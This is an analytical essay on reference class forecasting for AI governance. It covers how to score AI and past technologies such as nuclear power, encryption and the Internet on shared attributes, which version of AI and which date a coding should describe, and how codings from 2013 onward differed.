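# Which version of AI to compare with past technologies when AI keeps changing

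## What does it mean to code AI on attributes, and why does the date matter?

Reference class forecasting estimates how likely an event is from how often it happened in similar past cases. Someone who wants to know whether an international agency will one day inspect AI developers can list earlier technologies that alarmed governments and count how many came under such an agency. Writers have compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, genetic engineering and many other things. Some forecasters make the comparison systematic by scoring AI and each past technology on the same list of properties, then giving the most weight to the technologies whose scores are closest to AI's. But AI keeps changing, and the people who score it do not always mean the same thing by "AI", so its score depends on which AI they mean and at what time.

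### The outside view and the choice of a class

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came upon the idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish its book.

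Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's first approach the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case, such as how many chapters are written and how many remain. Fox's answer gave them the outside view, which sets those details aside and forecasts from the outcomes of similar cases. Those cases form the reference class, and the share of them in which an outcome occurred is that outcome's *base rate*. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor that the forecaster then adjusts for what is specific to the case. He calls the accuracy of the forecast for his own textbook a fluke, and bases his argument on the method's general merits.

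Fox could answer because curriculum teams resemble one another and he had known several. Most questions don't have such an obvious class of similar cases. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, imagine a patient who asks her physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician has records, but the people in them differ from her in age, weight and blood pressure, and had other surgeons in other hospitals. Keeping only the patients exactly like her might leave him with none, while keeping everyone would include many records that have little to do with her. His choice of records therefore affects the probability. Their harder example is an investor who wants the probability of a war in the Middle East within a year. Estimating it requires deciding whether to count biblical wars or only those since 1945, and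 whether a war that runs over several years is one case or several.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability as well as the frequentist one it is usually associated with. So a forecaster cannot avoid it by treating probabilities as degrees of belief.

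The candidate reference classes for AI are unusually varied. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies, including electricity, animals, bureaucracies and nuclear weapons. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim guesses how two well-known disputants would classify AI's next decade. The economist Robin Hanson would group it with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would group it with the evolution of intelligence, sped up. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) uses the term "reference class tennis" for the stalemate that follows when each side insists on its own class.

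In Muehlhauser's account, Yudkowsky thinks the outside view fails for unprecedented things, and that loose reasoning about causes is then the best anyone can do. Hanson, by contrast, distrusts categories invented for the occasion and prefers those that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Muehlhauser himself proposes using several categories at once and weighting each by its relevance.

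Scoring AI and its analogues on shared attributes makes that weighting explicit. An *analogue* is a past technology or event compared with AI. An *attribute* is a property that the forecaster scores for all of them, such as high barriers to competing in development. A technology's *coding* is its score on one attribute or its full set of scores. AI resembles both nuclear technology and the Internet to some degree, and the codings determine how much, so the forecaster doesn't have to group it with only one of them.

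Coding AI on attributes still requires judgment. Manheim's main point is that every reference class comes from some model of the world, and this is also true of lists of attributes. A coder who includes physical assets that governments can control, but leaves out speed of improvement, already has a view about what drives the outcome. Listing attributes does improve the debate, because a critic can object to one score or one missing attribute instead of having to accept or reject a whole class.

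Some evidence from business suggests that the approach works. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested it in two studies in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In the study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class of analogies did better than relying on a few that the decision maker knew well. In the study of film revenues, forecasts that weighted past films by similarity beat regression models. This evidence applies only loosely to AI, because transformative technologies appear a few times a century, while studios release films every week.

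### A base rate weighted by similarity

The formula is short:

P = (Σ wᵢ yᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

P is the probability that the outcome will occur for AI. The subscript i numbers the analogues, and Σ means the sum over all of them. For each analogue, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The *similarity weight* wᵢ is a positive number that gets smaller the further the analogue's coding is from AI's. The top line is therefore the total weight of the analogues for which the outcome occurred, and the bottom line is the total weight of all the analogues.

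Gilboa and his co-authors, who derive the formula from more basic assumptions, point out that two familiar methods are its extreme cases. If every analogue has the same weight, P is the ordinary base rate. If analogues with exactly AI's coding have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, P is the base rate within a narrow reference class. Weightings between these extremes use all the cases but count some more than others.

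To get from codings to weights, Gilboa and colleagues use a distance and let the weight fall exponentially with it:

dᵢ = √( Σⱼ aⱼ (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)² )  and  wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ)

Here j numbers the attributes, xᵢⱼ is analogue i's score on attribute j, xⱼ is AI's score on the same attribute, aⱼ is how much that attribute matters, and e is about 2.718. An analogue with the same scores as AI has distance 0 and weight 1. At distance 1 the weight is about 0.37, and at distance 2 it is about 0.14. Because xⱼ is used to calculate the distance to every analogue, a wrong score for AI can distort all the weights, while a wrong score for the Internet affects only the Internet's weight.

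The importances aⱼ can be estimated from data. In the method Gilboa and colleagues propose, a statistician predicts each past case from all the others and keeps the values of aⱼ that give the smallest squared errors. This is sensible for a hospital with thousands of patients, but with four past technologies and four attributes, there are as many importances to estimate as there are cases, so the fit would be meaningless. Forecasters of AI have to set the importances by judgment and say that they did.

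The formula does not pick up trends, which is a particular problem for AI. Suppose an outcome occurred in 10 percent of cases that score 1 on some attribute, 20 percent of those that score 2, and so on up to 40 percent at a score of 4. For a new case that scores 5, we would expect 50 percent, but the formula cannot give more than 40. If AI is more extreme on some attribute than any past technology, a weighted base rate will understate that attribute's effect.

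The formula also assumes the cases do not influence one another. Gilboa and colleagues give up on the Middle East example for this reason, since each war changes the odds of the next. Technology governance has a similar problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so the nuclear precedent may help cause the outcome that a forecaster uses it to predict.

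A base rate from four technologies also rests on a small sample. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, in which the sample can be small and the likeness weak. He complains that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify looser methods. This base rate is open to that complaint, however carefully somebody computed the weights. Combining analogies this way is probably better than choosing one, but the result has far less authority than Fox's figures for curriculum teams, even though Fox recalled those from memory.

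### A real coding sheet

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, contains an example of such codings. Vermeer wanted lessons for policy and computed no probabilities, but one of his tables scores four technologies on four attributes, which is the form the formula needs. "Dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military applications.

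| Attribute | Nuclear technology | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | No | No | Decreasing over time |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, most of this could go straight into the distance formula. The exception is the Internet's "decreasing over time", which can't be written as a single number until someone picks a date.

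The table has no column for AI. Vermeer explains that the best way to govern AI will depend on characteristics it has yet to acquire: how many resources a newcomer needs, what anyone can control, what people mainly use it for, what security risks it poses and whether people agree about those risks. He limits his study to generative AI, but writes that even this is not a single technology. Instead, he offers three scenarios. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it, perhaps including an "IAEA for AI". If the risks are minimal, the Internet is the better model. If the risks are substantial but the barriers are low, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies worked out shared rules.

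Each scenario in effect gives AI a different column, at least in part. The first has the same four entries as nuclear technology. In the low-barrier scenario, Vermeer supposes that developers might come to build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware, which would put the physical assets beyond effective control. Because he also regards AI as dual use, the column reads yes, yes, no, no, the same as for encryption products. Yet he recommends the genetic engineering model for this scenario, because American export controls on encryption went badly. That is reasonable advice for a policymaker, but a forecaster who wants to know what governments *will* do, not what they should do, would have to give encryption the largest weight.

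A reader trying to fill in the missing column from the rest of the study could justify either answer on barriers. Vermeer lists an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, citing a 2018 paper. In the low-barrier scenario, he assumes the opposite. The two are compatible because the first describes AI as it was and the second describes AI as it might become. But a bare "yes" or "no" in the column would not show which of these the coder meant.

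### Three dates

A score can involve three dates. The *coding date* is when the coder assigned the score. The *described date* is when the technology is supposed to have the attribute. The *target date* is when the forecast turns out true or false.

Suppose in December 2026 a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that an international agency will be inspecting AI developers by the end of 2035. The forecaster thinks about what it will take to compete in 2028 and enters "yes" for the attribute "high barriers". The coding date is December 2026, the described date is 2028, and the target date is the end of 2035.

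If the entry leaves out 2028, a colleague who reads "high barriers: yes, coded December 2026" could take it as a claim about 2026, 2028 or 2035. If the colleague has coded the same row "no" with 2032 in mind, the two entries will seem to conflict, though both may be correct. The confusion then affects the forecast, because a "yes" makes AI look more like nuclear technology, which has an international inspectorate, and a "no" makes it look more like encryption products, which have none.

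Readers can't infer from the coding date which period the coding describes. Vermeer published his table in August 2024, but according to a footnote, the genetic engineering column describes biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists agreed on restrictions for recombinant DNA research. Without the footnote, a reader would take the "no" under dual use for a judgment on modern biotechnology, and might well object to it.

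Kahneman dealt with the same difficulty by asking Fox to consider the other teams when they were "at the same point in the process" as his own, with a year of work behind them. An expert can line up the stages of curriculum projects, but people disagree about what stage AI has reached and how soon the next one will come. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a rival group that regards AI as a normal technology, and says the main disagreement is about what AI will become. The Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and invalidate the other group's calculations. The two groups could give today's AI identical scores on every attribute and still choose different analogues, because they are thinking of AI at different dates.

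Even when a sheet has all three dates, "AI" can be ambiguous. In any given year, it may mean the systems customers are using, the most capable models developers are about to finish, or a transformative AI that nobody has built, and these can score differently on the same attribute.

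## Should a coding describe deployed systems, near-term frontier systems or transformative AI?

*Deployed systems* are the AI that customers and institutions use on the coding date. *Near-term frontier systems* are the most capable models that developers will probably have within about one to three years. *Transformative AI* is a hypothetical AI whose effects would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The coding's *referent* is whichever of these the coder describes. Here are rough scores for each on two attributes, one from Vermeer's list and one that economists care about.

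| Referent | High barriers to competing in development | Large effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed systems | Moderate and falling | Small so far |
| Near-term frontier systems | High | Larger, by an uncertain amount |
| Transformative AI | Unknown | Yes, by definition |

The scores for barriers rest partly on *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They report that training one leading language model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that a handful of companies dominate the work in the United States. But open models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly, and the economists cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. At that rate, matching today's best model three years from now would take about a twenty-seventh of the computing.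 Catching up with a deployed system therefore gets easier every year, even though building the next frontier system remains very expensive.

For transformative AI, the barriers depend on how somebody builds it. A coder who imagines huge data centres will enter "high", and one who imagines a clever algorithm on ordinary hardware will enter "low". The last cell of the table needs no evidence, because an AI without large effects wouldn't count as transformative. The choice of row changes the weight of every analogue.

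### Scores that someone can check

The main reason to code deployed systems is that other people can check the scores. Carollo and colleagues looked for AI's effects in American statistics up to mid-2026 and found that adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They also found that the effects on jobs are small and mixed, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Two coders who disagree about "large effect on the economy" can use these figures to argue their case, but for transformative AI they can only compare what each of them imagines.

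Even these observations partly reflect expectations about future AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Companies build data centres partly to meet demand they expect later, and investors buy shares for future profits. A coder who attributed the full 0.6 percent to deployed AI would therefore be counting effects that come partly from expectations about later systems.

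In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to a worse version of this confusion, which he kept meeting in arguments about nanotechnology and human enhancement. These arguments start with a technology that might be possible, such as a treatment that stops ageing, and move to a consequence that demands attention now, such as the claim that anyone who opposes the research is complicit in murder. The speaker drops the "if" along the way, a move Nordmann calls "foreshortening the conditional". He does not object to the full conditional, which may be true.

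One of Nordmann's examples comes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces held around 2006. According to the draft minutes, paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits per minute, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress the interfaces might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the minutes gave no reason to expect the rate to continue. He thought people were relying on the credibility of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, in fields where nobody had established anything like it.

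A coding sheet makes it very easy to lose the condition attached to a forecast. Since at least 2013, forecasters have scored a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Suppose one of them believes that only two or three countries will be able to afford AGI if it arrives. The sheet has a cell for "high barriers" but none for the condition, so the forecaster enters "yes". The formula then treats this "yes" the same as the one for nuclear technology, which already exists.

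Nordmann also used an example from AI, which has held up less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. To Nordmann, this turned uncertainty into a reason for concern and put the burden of proof on the sceptic. Twenty years later, Bostrom's claim looks modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it comes, expected it around 2050. Nordmann was right about the form of the argument, but the possibility deserved attention anyway.

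Nordmann did accept one kind of projection. He wrote that people who worried about global warming had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and their forecast didn't need any scientific breakthrough. By that standard, a coder may project AI's scores along a trend that someone has examined. The coder can also treat the trend itself as an attribute, since "improving quickly" is true of AI today and anyone can check it. Nordmann would not allow a score that depends on abilities nobody has yet produced.

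### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from tasks that it can't do at all today. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) distinguishes two ways to forecast AI. One extrapolates from what AI can do and how fast it has improved. The other estimates how hard a task is from first principles, using facts such as how much computation the brain needs and how much training data exists. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but fails badly for tasks that it can't do at all. Forecasters who extrapolate tend to picture today's AI with slightly wider skills.

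Descriptions of AI have gone out of date as the technology has changed. In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, so computers would do best on problems that people could specify precisely. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, removed the need for such rules. Economists later described AI as "prediction machines", after a book of that name, because the leading systems of 2012 to 2019 were good at classifying and predicting. Generative AI, which writes text and makes images, didn't fit that description either.

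The third example is a table that Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, published in 2016 to show executives what AI could do. Erdil points out that it lists none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics. But Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, was describing the AI that companies were then deploying, which mostly turned one input into one simple response. His rule of thumb was that AI could automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". He allowed for a breakthrough, though he saw no clear path to one. The table was a good coding of the systems deployed in 2016, but it would have been a mistake to use it for a forecast about 2025.

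Erdil's last example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it from four numbers:

- Language models could affect about 20 percent of American tasks, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth its cost for about 23 percent of those, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision.
- Where it is worth the cost, it would save about 30 percent of the labour cost.
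- Labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15 percent.

The share of tasks that get cheaper is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent. If a task costs 15 percent less, the same money buys 17.6 percent more of it (1/0.85 = 1.176). Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives 0.8 percent. Using the 15 percent saving instead gives 0.69 percent, close to the upper limit of 0.71 percent in the draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

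Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), but he objects that AI will be something else in ten years. Updating the inputs doesn't answer that objection if the estimate still describes the same kind of AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with a newer estimate that 42 percent of jobs are potentially exposed. That figure counts jobs in which generative AI could automate at least half the activities, so it isn't strictly comparable with Acemoglu's 20 percent. But if we substitute it and change nothing else, Acemoglu's result rises only to about 1.4 percent.

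Acemoglu had also considered future tasks, but drew the opposite conclusion. In the same abstract, he warns that even 0.71 percent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while later tasks will depend more on context and have no clear measure of success to learn from. So both expect future AI to face different tasks from today's, but they disagree about whether it will do them well.

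Erdil is optimistic because human brains already do these tasks with resources we can estimate. He thinks developers can already match the brain's computing power, its lifetime of training computation and, for most tasks, its data, but still lack an equally good algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, and he guesses that AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. He has no idea how many more they will need, so he spreads the probability evenly over the remaining powers of ten. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten that remain after 10^30, or 20 percent, or three of the 19 that remain after 10^26, about 16 percent. He halves the 20 percent because the model may be wrong, which gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since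 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

This calculation is rough, and its result depends mostly on the even spread. Nordmann's paper also contains an objection to it: something can be physically possible without being technically possible, meaning that people can build it. The brain proves only physical possibility. Erdil at least estimates the probability that people will build human-level AI. But a forecaster who accepted his 10 percent would still put 90 percent on a 2030 without it, and it would be odd to fill in the whole column as though it had arrived.

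### The record so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, scores recent forecasts, including his own. He finds that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026, a level he had expected around 2030.

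This looks like a clear win for Erdil, but I would give it less weight than it first seems to deserve.

AI could already solve some FrontierMath problems when Todd made his forecast, so this is the kind of task for which Erdil recommends extrapolation. Todd says he extrapolated badly because he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and didn't see that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Other people extrapolated well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly followers of a newsletter about AI. Half of the 421 expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent.

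Research mathematics is a better test of Erdil's view, because in 2024 AI could hardly do it. In a survey that December, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Even an accurate coding of AI's mathematical ability in 2024 would have been useless two years later.

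Sceptics can point to a longer record of people expecting human-level AI too soon, but the evidence for it is weaker than often assumed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares old public predictions with newer ones. All six from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which was more optimistic than most later ones. But the median answer in an early survey of 63 researchers was 50 years. The record is also skewed because only the early predictions with short timelines have had time to fail. These six failed predictions are a good reason not to treat transformative AI as certain by any particular date, but they don't show that AI researchers as a group have always been too optimistic.

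### Ability and effect

Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its effects have gone wrong in different ways. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. Eight days later, he described the signs of higher productivity in the economy as "debatable and not large". The two judgments are compatible. In July he had told the Chinese business reporter 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to gain much from AI, that most had not really begun to use it at scale, and that some had become less productive while their staff experimented.

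The same article has an example from Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD. People predicted that AI would make radiologists useless once it could read scans. It learned to read scans, but hospitals wanted more radiologists, because each could now handle many more images.

Todd badly underestimated the mathematics but was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey erred in both directions. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

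Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its economic effects. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth, first overall and then in three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents could assume that regulation or social norms would delay its use. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario, compared with 2.5 percent overall. Most of the disagreement among experts was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

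Growth of 3.5 percent has precedents in the decades after the Second World War. If these economists are right, an AI that outperforms people at most tasks might still not be transformative, because transformative AI is defined by its effects. A coder who means "AI that can do nearly everything" should write that on the sheet, because "transformative AI" also implies a large economic effect, which these economists, at least, don't expect to follow automatically. Similarly, evidence that the next models will be much better at mathematics justifies a higher score for mathematical ability, but it is little help in predicting whether they will be hard to govern or quick to spread.

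### The near-term frontier as a compromise

Coding the models expected in the next one to three years seems to avoid the worst problems of the other two options, because the coder isn't limited to last year's products and doesn't have to imagine a technology that may be decades away. The projection extends a known trend only a short way, which even Nordmann might accept, and it can soon be checked. On three of the five benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey, the one-year forecasts were within about eight percentage points or nearly exact.

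Forecasts can still be wrong. On a test of professional cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, in May, a model from the AI company Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

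The meaning of "near-term frontier" also changes over time. In December 2026 it means models of roughly 2027 to 2029, and a year later it will mean those of 2028 to 2030. By then customers may be using some of the systems that the first coding described as future ones. If codings of the "near-term frontier" don't state which dates they describe, a difference between two of them can look like a change in AI when only the period covered has shifted.

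The near-term frontier also isn't always halfway between the other two. In the table at the start, barriers are moderate for deployed systems, high for near-term frontier systems, and could be anything for transformative AI. A forecaster who codes the near-term frontier as a compromise could therefore end up with a more extreme score on barriers than either alternative would give. Coding the near-term frontier makes sense when the question depends on the models of the next few years.

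### Matching the referent to the outcome

That suggests coding the AI that would cause the outcome, as it would be at the time it did so. The forecaster first writes down how the outcome could come about, then identifies which AI would be involved and in what year, and scores that AI. That year becomes the described date, which can be well before the target date if the outcome takes time to follow.

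In December 2026, a forecaster might estimate the chance that the United States will, by the end of 2027, require a licence to release the most capable AI models. Legislators would have about a year to draft, negotiate and pass a bill. They would mostly be reacting to products their constituents use and to incidents that have already happened or will happen within months. For attributes such as harm to the public or effect on jobs, the coding should describe systems deployed in 2026 and 2027, because any harm from human-level AI in 2035 would come too late to influence the vote.

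Barriers to development, by contrast, should be scored for building a frontier model in 2027, because the law would apply to companies that build the most capable models, and a licence is easier to enforce on five companies than on five hundred. The coder should enter "high", even though the barriers to matching an older product are lower. A single forecast can therefore need scores for different versions of AI. The coding sheet is less tidy as a result, but scoring every attribute for the same system would get one of them wrong.

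A forecaster might be estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2040. If they have in mind an AI seizing power in the late 2030s, today's deployed systems are a poor guide. The coding should describe an AI capable of seizing power, with whatever barriers and physical assets it would probably have. That AI may not exist by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by then will be comparable to electricity's, 24 percent to agriculture's and 11 percent to that of the rise of humans. On those figures, the probability of transformative AI by 2040 is very roughly a third.

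The analogues can only help estimate how likely a catastrophe is *if* such an AI exists. Suppose that estimate is 10 percent. With a 35 percent chance that the AI exists, this route contributes 3.5 percentage points to the forecast. Using the full 10 percent would treat the AI's existence as certain, which is Nordmann's foreshortened conditional.

Other routes to the same catastrophe may require the coder to describe a different version of AI. For example, someone might use AI to help make a biological weapon. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's rating of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which forecasters had given only a 30 percent chance. A model could qualify as "high" by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. For this route, the coder should describe systems that people are using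 now or will be using in a few years. Low barriers to developing these systems would increase the risk, because more developers could release a model without safeguards. For an AI that seizes power, the forecaster might care more about whether governments can find and shut down the data centres. A single row labelled "AI, 2040" would not distinguish between these two routes.

The rule requires a theory of how the outcome would happen, which is the inside view that reference class forecasting was supposed to avoid. Two forecasters with different theories will choose different referents, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is right. Deadlines add another difficulty, because a catastrophe "by 2040" could happen in 2029 or 2039, and the AI in those years could be very different.

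It fails more seriously when people act on what they expect AI to become. Legislators might pass a licensing law in 2027 because they fear the AI of 2035. Their belief about future AI would have caused the law, since the AI of 2035 would not yet exist and the systems deployed in 2027 might have done little to provoke it. Such beliefs already influence large investments, as the data centres and share prices in Furman's estimate show, and they could influence votes too.

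In such cases the coder should score AI as the people making the decision imagine it, and label the scores as those people's beliefs. A legislator who thinks only two companies will ever be able to build dangerous AI may support licences even if that belief is false. The coder can use hearings, draft bills and polls as evidence of what these people think, instead of guessing. Forecasters who are worried about AI have a particular reason to check this evidence, because they may overestimate how worried others are. In Epoch AI's survey, three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, and the respondents as a group expected about three times as much public concern as the polls found.

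## How did codings made around 2015, 2020 and 2025 differ?

In published codings of AI, coders rarely state which version they mean, but readers can usually tell from the surrounding argument. The clearest examples from around 2015 come from one institute, whose researchers were worried about a future AGI. Between 2017 and 2020, political scientists mostly scored narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task, because they wanted to know how it would affect armed forces. Since 2024, coders have described a mix of the AI people use now and the AI they expect or fear, sometimes in the same article.

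### 2013 to 2015: a future AGI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, asked Jonah Sinick to look into how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives their first findings. The two men settled on six features of AGI's future invention and compared past cases with them. Here are the features, each followed by their verdict on the 2008 financial crisis:

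- AGI may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time. The crisis was also unexpected, although financial crises happen fairly regularly.
- The world may have very little experience with AGI when it becomes a threat. The crisis was new in degree but not in kind.
- A good outcome may require solving a difficult global coordination problem. Avoiding the crisis would have taken national coordination, which they considered fairly similar.
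- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance. Sinick had not looked deeply enough to say whether this was true of the crisis.
- Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem. The crisis threatened almost nobody's life, and some of the key figures received large bonuses, though officials plausibly had reputations to protect.
- A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere. The crisis was far smaller, but it came closer to this scale than the other risks they examined.

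Sinick concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully. He had read one book about the crisis, by the economist Alan Blinder, and Muehlhauser described the investigation as shallow.

They rejected climate change as an analogue partly because its harms fall mainly on disadvantaged people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal reason to prevent them. They also thought the expected damage was very small compared with that from AGI, even though they put the median loss for the world's poorest people at about 20 percent of GDP a year. They rejected geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and critical infrastructure, because the expected damage was again too small. The highest estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 crisis had cost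 Americans alone about $13 trillion.

The size of the possible disaster therefore seems to have mattered more than the other features, so it would have a large importance aⱼ in the distance formula. A large aⱼ makes it hard for any past event to resemble AGI, since very few have threatened everyone.

Muehlhauser and Sinick also took all six features from AGI itself, so AGI scores "yes" or "probably yes" on every one. Such a list shows which of AGI's features a past case shares, but it leaves out features that the past case has and AGI lacks. Smallpox eradication, for instance, had an effective vaccine. If AGI has nothing comparable, that is an important difference that none of the six features would capture.

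The feature about incentives depends on what policy-makers believe. Sinick pointed out that people who think AI risk is large may act because their own lives are at stake, while people who think it is small may leave the problem to somebody else. So the "yes" applies to an AGI whose danger policy-makers have recognised.

Recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, was on MIRI's list of cases to study later. Two years afterwards, Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared AI safety work with the 1975 meeting, which also ended a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments. Katja Grace chose her attributes after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, about what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. She wanted to know whether efforts with these traits ever succeed:

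- Novelty: the predicted event is unlike earlier problems.
- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast is more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specific solution: the work has little use unless the predicted problem is real.
- Low feedback: people have one attempt, with few chances to find out whether their work is helping.
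- Early action: work starts at least fifteen years before the predicted event.

Grace found Asilomar a fairly good match for AI on novelty, complexity and feedback. The risks of recombinant DNA were new, though probably less new than those of AI, because scientists had handled dangerous organisms before, whereas nobody had experience of universal unemployment or government by non-humans. Reasoning about both was speculative, and in both cases a mistake might be too terrible to learn from. She had trouble comparing how specific the solutions were. Apart from better laboratory safety, most of the precautions associated with Asilomar were of little use unless the danger was real. AI safety work varied more, from basic decision theory, which had some value even if there was no danger, to strategies for containing a dangerous system, which had none in that case.

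The two differed clearly on scientific concern. Many of the leading molecular biologists signed the letter that called for the moratorium, and three of the conference's five organisers later won Nobel Prizes. By contrast, Grace wrote, "AI researchers are rarely the people leading action on AI risk", and experts' public positions on it were more mixed. The biologists were divided as well. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the letter but soon changed his mind.

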